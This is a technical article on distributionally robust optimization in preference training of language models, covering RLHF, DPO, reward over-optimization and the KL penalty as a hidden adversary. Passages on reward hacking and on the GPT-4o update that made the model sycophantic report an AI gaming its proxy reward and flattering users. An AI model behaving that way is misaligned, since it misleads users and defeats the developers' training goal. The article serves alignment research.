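# Distributionally robust optimization in AI alignment training

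## What can go wrong when a model is trained on a stand-in for human values?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a branch of mathematical optimization for decisions that depend on a probability distribution nobody knows exactly. The decision-maker defines an ambiguity set, which contains the distributions that the evidence allows, and chooses the decision with the best worst-case result across that set. Operations researchers developed the method for problems such as how much stock to order. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, now apply it to training language models because the score maximised in training is only an estimate of what people value.

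### How preference training works

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to fit a language model to human wishes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the usual procedure into three phases. In the first, developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on good example answers. The result is the reference policy, $\pi_0$. A policy assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$, so a language model is a policy.

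In the second phase the reference policy generates two responses to each prompt and a human labeller marks the better one. Comparisons have to become scores before a computer can maximise anything, and the standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden true reward $r^*$, and that the chance of one response winning depends on the difference between the two rewards:

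$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A response with a one-point lead wins about 73 per cent of comparisons, and a three-point lead raises that to 95 per cent. Only differences matter, so adding the same amount to every response to a prompt changes nothing. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict the labels. Writing $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser of each pair, they choose the proxy reward $\hat r$ that minimises

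$$-\,\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The third phase trains the policy itself, by reinforcement learning, to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

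Their own contribution, direct preference optimization (DPO), removes the separate reward model. The starting point is that the objective above has an exact solution for any reward $r$:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over all possible responses, which is too expensive to compute, and that had made the solution hard to use. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

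$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Now put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$, and it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy, the reference policy and the preference pairs:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

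Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of winning responses and lowers that of losing ones, with the largest corrections on pairs that the current policy ranks the wrong way round. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty is still implicit in the use of the reference policy. DPO also still relies on a proxy, since $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ works as an implicit reward learned from the same finite set of comparisons.

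### Over-optimization

A proxy for human values may be harmful even if its errors on its training data are small. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) explain why in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Training changes which responses the model produces, and therefore where the reward model, which serves as the proxy, has to extrapolate. As developers optimize harder against the reward model, the responses move further from those on which it was checked.

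The classic measurement of the damage is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labellers cost too much to consult without limit, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. They optimised by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

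The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, reached a peak and then fell, and this pattern is reward over-optimization. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)}$ as the distance from the starting policy, and the starting policy's gold score set to zero, two simple curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

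where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The first curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and is back at zero at $d=a/b$, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. Past that point the formula puts the policy below the reference policy on the true reward, the condition for reward hacking in the strict sense. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-$n$ formula from runs with $n$ up to 1,000 and then checked it at $n$ up to 60,000, so its success there was a real prediction. Larger proxies gave higher peaks. Most of their reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. In runs that had one, the gold score followed the same curve against distance and simply stopped earlier along it, though they warned that this result might depend on the training settings.

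Simple random error cannot by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, so the true reward still rises, on average by half a point for each point gained on the proxy. Gao and colleagues' proof that the true reward keeps rising covers only independent noise that is normally distributed or tightly bounded, so other kinds of noise might still contribute to the fall. They expect most of the decline to come from the proxy failing outside its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, and optimization will then produce answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

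Gao and colleagues' experiment did not model the gap between what labellers mark and what people want, because the gold model's labels were correct by construction. They also cautioned that the curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not do.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same problem in DPO and related methods. It found that the reinforcement learning curve above also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic, when quality was measured by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers.

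Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far developers can optimize a reward with a given amount of data. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed for the policy. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data contain no information about any others, so the best anyone can do is pick the top response from those $2M$. If rewards follow a bell curve, the expected reward of that top response grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of responses. Doubling the data therefore raises the useful KL budget by a fixed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

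Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for about 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm did almost as well (99.0 against 99.2 per cent with noiseless labels), so the slow growth is better established than its exact shape. The tests selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool, without human labels or actual policy training.

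Deployed products have no gold score, so the problem shows up through complaints. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In passages quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the primary signal that had kept sycophancy in check. This is one company's diagnosis of one incident, but it illustrates how adding a plausible measure of user satisfaction could make the training target worse.

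### Choosing against the worst case

DRO responds to this problem by refusing to stake everything on one estimate. In its general form it picks the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal U}\;\mathbb E_{Z\sim P}\big[u(\pi,Z)\big].$$

Here $Z$ is whatever the designers are unsure about, $u(\pi,Z)$ is the value of the policy once $Z$ is settled, and $\mathcal U$ is the ambiguity set. The inner minimisation, usually known as the adversary, finds the member of the set that is worst for the policy on the table. It is a mathematical device, and no actual attacker need exist. (Some researchers prefer to minimise regret, the shortfall from the best policy for the same reward.)

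The formula's behaviour depends on which distributions $\mathcal U$ contains. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) describe two extremes in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. If the set contains only the true distribution, the formula reduces to ordinary maximisation of expected value. If it contains every distribution over the possible values of $Z$, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst value, and the formula becomes robust optimization, which ignores probabilities.

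The idea goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. In a 1939 paper he defined loss, risk and the decision rule that minimises the greatest risk (MacTutor, *Abraham Wald*), and he included the rule in the general theory of his *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). In the rule's maximin form, the decision-maker judges each option by its worst outcome and picks the one whose worst outcome is least bad. Herbert Scarf applied this approach to uncertain probabilities in 1958. He considered a newspaper seller who knows only the mean and variance of demand, and looked for the order that maximises expected profit under the least favourable distribution with that mean and variance. Soyster proposed robust optimization in 1973, but it attracted little attention until the late 1990s. It treats every possibility in its set alike, so it can be too cautious for practical use. *Distributionally Robust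 Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the interest in DRO to that concern. Delage and Ye introduced the name in 2010.

Suppose two reward functions both fit the preference data. The designers give the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2, and they must choose one of three policies.

| Policy | Value under reward 1 | Value under reward 2 | Expected value | Worst case |
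|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −3 | 7.4 | −3 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 5.2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A has the highest expected value, but C has the best worst case. Choosing C gives up seven points if reward 1 is the true reward, to avoid a loss of three points if it is not.

DRO also allows positions in between. Suppose the designers distrust the figure of 0.2 and assume only that the probability of reward 2 lies between 0.2 and some upper limit. Reward 2 is the bad case for A and B, so the adversary sets the probability to that limit. A is the best choice while the limit is below about 0.44, B is best from there up to 0.75, and C is best only above that. With the same policies and evidence, the choice depends on how much the designers distrust their own probabilities.

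### Four things that can be uncertain

The $Z$ in the formula can stand for quite different things, and a method that guards against one may do nothing about the others.

The reward function used in training may be wrong. If labellers tended to mark confident answers as better, the proxy may reward confidence, while another function that rewards only accuracy fits the same comparisons nearly as well. The ambiguity set then consists of candidates for the true reward function, each of which is a value realization. The three-policy example has an ambiguity set of this kind.

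The prompts and labels may also differ from those that apply when the chatbot is in use. For example, the developers may have collected questions from adults with colds when the users are parents of newborns, or some labellers may have clicked on the wrong answer. In this case, the adversary alters the data. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, classifies distributionally robust DPO this way, with the distribution of preferences allowed to vary within a set distance of the training sample.

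People also disagree, and more data will not change that. Some patients want blunt odds and others find them cruel. Wang and colleagues give each user a separate reward function and define the true reward as the average over the population. This definition is common but optional, and the average can rise while a minority does worse. A designer who objects to that can let the adversary pick the group whose preferences count.

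Even with the right reward, representative data and no disagreement, a language model can occasionally give a harmful answer because it samples its responses at random. One answer in ten thousand might recommend a fatal dose, and this would barely change the average over all answers. It would have a much larger effect on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a set fraction of cases with the worst outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues describe a result from mathematical finance that, under a mild technical condition, every coherent risk measure equals a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions. CVaR is a coherent risk measure, so it fits the DRO formula. Here the adversary leaves the reward function unchanged and moves probability towards the model's own worst outputs.

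## How does distributionally robust optimization turn uncertainty into a penalty?

Suppose developers have ten estimates of the reward for one response, perhaps from ten separately trained reward models, and give each estimate a probability of one tenth. Eight of the estimates are 2 and two are −1, so the mean is 1.4 and the minimum is −1. For another response to the same prompt, all ten estimates are 1.2. A policy that maximises expected reward chooses the first response because its mean is higher, regardless of how much the estimates disagree, though many people would hesitate to do so.

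### Risk, ambiguity and the mean

Expected return is linear in the reward. Let $P$ be a distribution over reward functions $R$, and let $\bar r_P(x,y)$ be the average reward that $P$ gives to response $y$. Then

$$J_P(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\mathbb E_{R\sim P}[R(x,y)]\big]=\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\bar r_P(x,y)\big].$$

Two reward distributions with the same mean give every policy the same expected return, which Wang and colleagues state as a formal proposition. The KL penalty of RLHF does not involve the reward, so adding it doesn't change this. Training on the ten estimates therefore leads to the same optimal policy as training on a reward known to be 1.4, and so would training on five estimates of 10 and five of −7.2.

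Choosing responses by their mean reward is sound if the probabilities are right. When a distribution correctly sums up the evidence, responses chosen for a mean of 1.4 have true rewards that average 1.4. When the probabilities are wrong, optimization favours decisions that the errors make look better than they are. Kuhn and colleagues note that different fields call this effect the optimizer's curse, optimization bias or overfitting. A penalty on uncertain rewards therefore has to be justified by doubts about the probabilities, not by spread alone.

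Economists call a gamble risky if its probabilities are known and ambiguous if they are at least partly unknown. Kuhn and colleagues trace the distinction to work by Keynes and Knight in 1921. Daniel Ellsberg illustrated it in 1961 with two urns of red and blue balls. One urn holds 50 of each colour, and the mix in the other is unknown. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins the prize. No single probability distribution can explain that preference, because it would have to give both red and blue a chance below one half in the unknown urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility, published in 1989, explains it with a rule under which a person holds a set of distributions and judges each bet by the worst of them. DRO judges a policy the same way. Ellsberg's example shows how people choose, but developers who copy the rule still need a reason to think that their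 own probabilities are wrong.

### Removing the inner minimisation

Solving DRO directly requires a new search for the worst distribution every time the policy changes. Duality replaces this inner minimisation with a maximisation over one or two extra numbers. Training can then adjust those numbers and the policy together, because both updates aim to increase the same objective.

The simplest ambiguity set to work through is bounded reweighting. Write $p_i$ for the original probability of estimate $r_i$, $q_i$ for the probability that the adversary gives it, and $w_i=q_i/p_i$ for the ratio. The adversary may multiply any probability by at most $1/\alpha$, so it solves

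$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb E_P[w\,r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le w\le 1/\alpha,\qquad \mathbb E_P[w]=1.$$

The last condition makes the new probabilities add up to one. Now drop that condition and charge for breaking it, at a price $\tau$. The objective becomes $\tau+\mathbb E_P[w(r-\tau)]$, and the adversary can treat each estimate separately. It sets $w=1/\alpha$ for every estimate below $\tau$ and $w=0$ for every estimate above it. The price that makes the probabilities add up again is the one that maximises the result:

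$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(r)=\max_\tau\Big\{\tau-\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb E_P\big[(\tau-r)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. This is CVaR for a worst fraction of $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.4$, the worst four of the ten estimates are −1, −1, 2 and 2, and they average 0.5. The formula agrees: its best $\tau$ is 2, and $2-2.5\times0.2\times3=0.5$. In the adversary's terms, each low estimate has gone from a probability of 0.1 to the maximum of 0.25.

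At $\alpha=1$ no reweighting is possible and the value is the mean. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the value falls to the worst case, and *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) uses this range to connect average-case with worst-case training. In this example the value reaches −1 at $\alpha=0.2$, because the two low estimates then make up the whole tail. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) calls the set of bounded reweightings a "budgeted uncertainty set" and shows that the worst-case cost is piecewise linear in the cap. For the ten estimates there is only one linear piece, on which raising the cap by one unit lowers the value by 0.6.

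Other sets limit the total change in the probabilities instead of each change separately. A $\phi$-divergence does this with a convex function $\phi$ that is zero at 1: it charges $\phi(w)$ for each ratio and averages the charges. The same argument as before, with a second price $\lambda$ for the divergence itself, gives

$$\min_{Q:\,D_\phi(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_Q[r]=\sup_{\tau,\ \lambda>0}\Big\{\tau-\lambda\varepsilon-\lambda\,\mathbb E_P\Big[\phi^*\Big(\frac{\tau-r}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\},$$

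where $\phi^*(t)=\sup_{s\ge0}\{ts-\phi(s)\}$. This is a result of Kuhn and colleagues, rewritten for rewards instead of losses. It holds for adversaries that only reweight the outcomes already present, provided that the radius is positive and $\phi$ is continuous at 1.

In the table, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the estimates, $m$ is the lowest reward that the adversary may use, and all expectations use the original probabilities.

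| Ambiguity set | Limit on the adversary | Value after removing the inner minimisation | Ten estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded reweighting | $w\le1/\alpha$ | $\max_\tau\{\tau-\mathbb E[(\tau-r)_+]/\alpha\}$ | 0.5 at $\alpha=0.4$ |
| KL | $\mathbb E[w\log w]\le\varepsilon$ | $\sup_{\eta>0}\{-\eta\log\mathbb E[e^{-r/\eta}]-\eta\varepsilon\}$ | 0.81 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
| Chi-squared | $\mathbb E[(w-1)^2]\le\varepsilon$ | $\mu-\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, while no ratio reaches zero | 1.02 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
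| Total variation | $\tfrac12\mathbb E\lvert w-1\rvert\le\varepsilon$ | $\max_{c\ge m}\{\mathbb E[\min(r,c)]-\varepsilon(c-m)\}$ | 1.1 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
| Wasserstein-1 | cost of moving the rewards $\le\varepsilon$ | $\mu-\varepsilon$ | 1.3 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ |

Four of these sets have the same radius, 0.1, but their penalties range from 0.1 to almost 0.6, so a radius is meaningful only if the developers say which divergence it measures.

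### The KL adversary

The KL set is the most common in work on language models, partly because its formula fits the exponentials that already run through RLHF and DPO. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, apply it to the reward of a single response. Their adversary faces no hard limit. It may choose any distribution $Q$, but it pays a price $\eta$ for each unit of KL divergence from the developers' distribution $P$:

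$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\big\}.$$

In terms of the ratios, the adversary minimises $\mathbb E_P[w\,r+\eta\,w\log w]$ subject to $\mathbb E_P[w]=1$. Setting the derivative for each estimate equal to the price $\tau$ gives $r+\eta(\log w+1)=\tau$. So $\log w$ is a constant minus $r/\eta$, and after scaling the probabilities to add up to one,

$$w^*=\frac{e^{-r/\eta}}{M},\qquad M=\mathbb E_P\big[e^{-r/\eta}\big].$$

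The adversary thus tilts the distribution exponentially towards low rewards. Next, put $\log w^*=-r/\eta-\log M$ into the objective. The KL term becomes $-\mathbb E_{Q^*}[r]-\eta\log M$, the expected reward cancels, and what remains is

$$\tilde r=-\eta\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{-r/\eta}\big].$$

$Q^*$ minimizes the adversary's objective. Rearranging the definitions shows that the objective at any distribution $Q$ is exactly $\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)$ higher than at $Q^*$, and a KL divergence is never negative.

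The result is the entropic risk measure, a standard tool in mathematical finance. Developers can use it as an effective reward in place of the single proxy score. The effective reward never exceeds the mean. It approaches the mean as the adversary's penalty for moving away from the original distribution grows without limit, because the adversary then stays at that distribution. As the penalty falls to zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest estimate.

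At $\eta=1$, the tilt raises the combined probability of the two low estimates from 0.2 to about 0.83, which makes the expected reward under the tilted distribution −0.50. The adversary's penalty for the change adds 0.93, so the effective reward is 0.43. At $\eta=0.25$, nearly all the probability is on −1, the penalty adds about 0.40, and the effective reward is −0.60. The unanimous response's effective reward stays at 1.2, so it now ranks higher in both cases.

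A hard limit on the KL divergence leads to the same tilt, except that the optimization finds the penalty coefficient $\eta$ instead of the developers setting it. This is why the table has a maximum over $\eta$. A radius of 0.1 corresponds to a coefficient of about 3.1, and a radius of 0.93 to a coefficient of 1.

Fixing the radius and fixing the penalty weight $\eta$ have different effects when the reward changes scale. If all ten estimates are multiplied by ten, the worst case within a fixed radius is also multiplied by ten. With $\eta$ fixed at 1, however, the effective reward drops from 0.43 to −8.39. Because $\eta$ is in units of reward, a value that is mild for one reward model may produce almost pure worst-case training for another.

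Hahami and colleagues also derive the opposite rule. If a response counts as "optimal" with a probability proportional to $e^{r/\eta}$, averaging that probability over the uncertain reward gives an effective reward of $+\eta\log\mathbb E_P[e^{r/\eta}]$. At $\eta=1$, the disputed response scores 1.79, well above its mean. Both calculations use the same ten estimates, so whether their disagreement lowers or raises the response's score depends on which rule the developers adopt.

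### Variance as a shortcut

The chi-squared set leads to a simpler penalty. As long as no ratio reaches zero, its $\phi^*(t)$ is $t+t^2/4$, and the general formula reduces to

$$\sup_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\mu-\lambda\varepsilon-\frac{\sigma^2}{4\lambda}\Big\}=\mu-\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

with the best $\lambda$ at $\sigma/(2\sqrt\varepsilon)$. The ten estimates have a variance of 1.44 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so a radius of 0.1 gives $1.4-1.2\times0.316=1.02$. The adversary has raised the combined probability of the low estimates from 20 to about 33 per cent.

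Variance appears in the KL formula too, as the first correction to the mean. Expanding the logarithm gives

$$-\eta\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{-r/\eta}\big]=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\eta^2}-\cdots,$$

where $\kappa_3=\mathbb E_P[(r-\mu)^3]$ measures how lopsided the distribution is. If the rewards follow a bell curve, everything after the variance vanishes and "mean minus variance over $2\eta$" is exact. Developers often use a penalty of this shape, with a coefficient that they tune by hand.

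The ten estimates do not follow a bell curve, so the shortcut is inexact. At $\eta=1$ it gives $1.4-0.72=0.68$, which is higher than the exact value of 0.43. Adding the third term gives 0.25, which is too low. At $\eta=0.25$ the shortcut gives $1.4-2.88=-1.48$, while the exact value is −0.60. The exact value could never be as low as −1.48. No estimate is below −1, so no distribution over them can have an average below −1, and the penalty on the adversary can only raise the value.

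The shortcut is exact for a different adversary, one penalized by $\eta$ for each unit of half the chi-squared divergence, provided that its ratios, $w=1-(r-\mu)/\eta$, are all positive. They are at $\eta=1$. At $\eta=0.25$, however, the high estimates would need a combined probability of −1.12 and the low ones 2.12. The shortcut gives −1.48 because it does not rule out such impossible probabilities.

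Hahami and colleagues illustrate the same failure with an ensemble of ten reward models, eight of which score a suspect response highly while two flag it. They still recommend the variance formula as a default, because ensembles usually have three to ten members, too few to estimate the higher terms. In small samples the exact formula is also too high on average, and a single low score can dominate it when $\eta$ is small. But they calculate that with five members the variance has a relative error of about 71 per cent. The variance formula is a reasonable default only when $\eta$ is large compared with the spread of the estimates. Developers can test for the worst failure, because the variance formula falls below every estimate exactly when $\eta<\sigma^2/\big(2(\mu-r_{\min})\big)$. For the ten estimates that threshold is 0.3.

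### Moving probability and moving rewards

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move up to a tenth of the total probability between outcomes. The most damaging move is from the best outcomes to the worst. Moving 0.1 from estimates of 2 to estimates of −1 lowers the average by $0.1\times3$, to 1.1. As Kuhn and colleagues explain, the total variation worst case is a mixture of CVaR and the single worst outcome. Here the CVaR is the average of the worst 90 per cent of the estimates, 1.33, and the mixture $0.9\times1.33+0.1\times(-1)$ is again 1.1.

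This calculation confines the adversary to rewards that already appear among the estimates, but the full total variation set does not. If the adversary can put a tenth of the probability on a reward of −1,000, the worst case is about −99. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that the worst case is infinitely bad whenever losses have no upper limit, however small the radius. The proof mixes a fraction $\varepsilon$ of an ever worse outcome into the original distribution, and every such mixture stays inside the set. Anyone who uses the full set therefore has to bound the reward first, and that bound may matter more than the radius.

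KL and chi-squared sets have the opposite limitation, because an outcome with zero probability under the original distribution keeps zero probability throughout the set. Rahimian and Mehrotra, citing work by Bayraksan and Love, report that total variation can both add and remove scenarios, whereas KL can only remove them. Since none of the ten estimates is −2, no KL set built on them, however large, includes a distribution that gives that reward any probability. If all ten reward models miss the same problem, a KL set built on their scores cannot account for it.

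Wasserstein distance allows for new outcomes, but moving probability to them increases the distance. It treats the two distributions as piles of sand and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) argues that KL-type sets leave out too many relevant distributions. In its numerical tests, Wasserstein sets gave more realistic worst cases than sets based on Burg entropy, which is KL divergence with its arguments swapped.

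The dual for Wasserstein-1 has only one price:

$$\min_{Q:\,W_1(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_Q[r]=\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\mathbb E_P\Big[\inf_z\big(z+\lambda\lvert z-r\rvert\big)\Big]-\lambda\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

If the penalty $\lambda$ per point is below 1, the adversary gains more from lowering a reward than it loses to the penalty, so it lowers rewards without limit. If $\lambda$ is 1 or more, it gains nothing by lowering them. The best choice is $\lambda=1$, which gives a worst-case mean reward of $\mu-\varepsilon$. With a radius of $\varepsilon=0.1$, the mean falls from 1.4 to 1.3, whether the adversary lowers all ten estimates by 0.1 or one of them by a full point.

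The penalty does not depend on the spread of the estimates. If each response has its own Wasserstein-1 set, the unanimous response also loses 0.1 and falls to 1.1, so the disputed response still scores higher. Such a set guards against the mean being off by a fixed amount, but not against disagreement between the estimates.

Linearity explains why. Wang and colleagues place a Wasserstein set around the learned reward and treat the rewards of all $n$ possible responses to a prompt as one vector. They measure distance between vectors with the $\ell_p$ norm. Only the mean reward affects expected return, and they prove that the set as a whole is equivalent to a simple ball of mean rewards, $\|s-\hat r\|_p\le\varepsilon$. For a policy with response probabilities $\pi$, the worst case over this ball is

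$$\langle\pi,\hat r\rangle-\varepsilon\,\|\pi\|_{p^*},\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1{p^*}=1.$$

With $p=\infty$, the adversary can lower every reward by $\varepsilon$, so all policies lose the same amount and their ranking is unchanged. With $p=1$, the reductions across all responses can total at most $\varepsilon$, and the penalty is $\varepsilon$ times the largest response probability. If the radius is 0.1, a policy that always gives the same answer loses 0.1, and one that gives each of two answers half the time loses 0.05. This penalty discourages relying on a single response, but it doesn't depend on how certain each reward is.

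### Conditional value at risk as risk and as ambiguity

The CVaR of the ten estimates is 0.5, and using it can reflect either an attitude to risk or a response to ambiguity. In the first case, the developers trust the ten probabilities but care only about the worst 40 per cent of cases. In the second, they distrust the probabilities but are sure that none is too low by more than a factor of 2.5, so they take the lowest expected reward that remains possible. By duality, both calculations give the same number, so readers cannot tell from it alone which the developers had in mind.

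The KL penalty can also be interpreted as either ambiguity about the probabilities or ordinary risk aversion. Under the risk-aversion interpretation, $-\eta\log\mathbb E[e^{-r/\eta}]$ is the guaranteed reward that a person with utility $-e^{-r/\eta}$, who is certain of the probabilities, would accept in exchange for the gamble. But if the reward already measures everything the designers value, there is no reason to apply another utility function to it, and only ambiguity justifies the penalty.

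Developers can also average over the worst cases and allow for errors in the distribution at the same time. Kuhn and colleagues show that a Wasserstein-1 radius of $\varepsilon$ lowers the CVaR of a reward by $\varepsilon/\alpha$. For the ten estimates, with $\alpha = 0.4$ and a radius of 0.1, CVaR falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The adversary can concentrate the entire shift on the worst 40 per cent, lowering each of those estimates by 0.25, two and a half times as far as it could lower all ten.

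The worst case also depends on whether the adversary picks one reward function for the whole policy or a separate one for each answer. Suppose there are two equally likely reward functions. One gives 2 to answer A and −1 to answer B, and the other gives the reverse. A policy that splits its answers evenly earns 0.5 under either function, so its worst case is 0.5 if the adversary must pick one function for the whole policy. If the adversary can pick a different function for each answer, both answers score −1 and splitting them doesn't help. Hahami and colleagues compute their effective reward separately for each response, so their method is of the more pessimistic kind. This makes it easy to add to existing training code, but it also lets the adversary combine low scores that no single reward function would give together.

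Finally, the same ten numbers could be one trusted reward model's scores for ten answers sampled from the policy. CVaR would again be 0.5, but raising it would require changing the policy's answers, not collecting better preference data.

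## Does the usual penalty for leaving the reference model already guard against bad rewards?

The KL penalty in standard preference training already protects against some errors in the reward. Maximising the proxy reward minus the penalty leads to the same policy as maximising the worst case over a particular set of alternative rewards. RLHF with this penalty is therefore a kind of robust optimization, even when that isn't the intent. How much this helps depends on which reward errors the set covers.

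The KL penalty in RLHF limits how far the policy can reweight its responses, whereas the KL sets described above limit how far an adversary can reweight the estimates of a reward. Under this penalty, the adversary changes the rewards themselves.

### The adversary behind the KL penalty

For a given prompt, let the adversary subtract an amount $\Delta(y)$ from the proxy reward of each response. A negative amount raises the reward. The amounts must satisfy

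$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}\big]\le 1.$$

The most that the adversary can take from any policy $\pi$ is then exactly the KL penalty. To see why, write $M$ for the expectation on the left and define a new distribution $\rho(y)=\pi_0(y)e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}/M$. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\rho)$ cannot be negative, and writing it out gives

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\Delta]\le\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)+\beta\log M.$$

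Since $M$ is at most 1, the last term is zero or negative, so no permitted $\Delta$ takes away more than the penalty. The choice $\Delta=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ takes away exactly that much, and it is permitted because the average of $\pi/\pi_0$ under $\pi_0$ is 1. Hence

$$\max_\pi\big\{\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\big\}=\max_\pi\min_\Delta\,\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r-\Delta].$$

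Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a general form of this result for reinforcement learning with any convex penalty. Their adversary is penalised for changing the reward rather than held to a hard limit, but for a single prompt and a KL penalty the worst case is the same. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derived the hard limit above and the corresponding limits for a wider family of divergences. They also showed that if the true reward equals $\hat r-\Delta$ for some permitted $\Delta$, the policy's true reward is guaranteed to be at least the value of the penalised objective.

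Take a prompt with two possible responses, which the reference policy gives equally often. Their proxy rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta=1$.

| Policy | Expected proxy reward | KL penalty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first response | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| First response 73%, second 27% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Reference policy, 50% each | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The middle policy is the best possible. Against it, the adversary lowers the reward for the first response by 0.38 and raises the reward for the second by 0.62, which leaves both worth 0.62. The policy then cannot gain by favoring either response, and the adversary cannot make it do worse by changing the amounts. Husain and colleagues prove that a regularized policy is always optimal for the adversary's reward. That is true here, but every other policy is optimal for that reward too, because both responses are worth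 the same.

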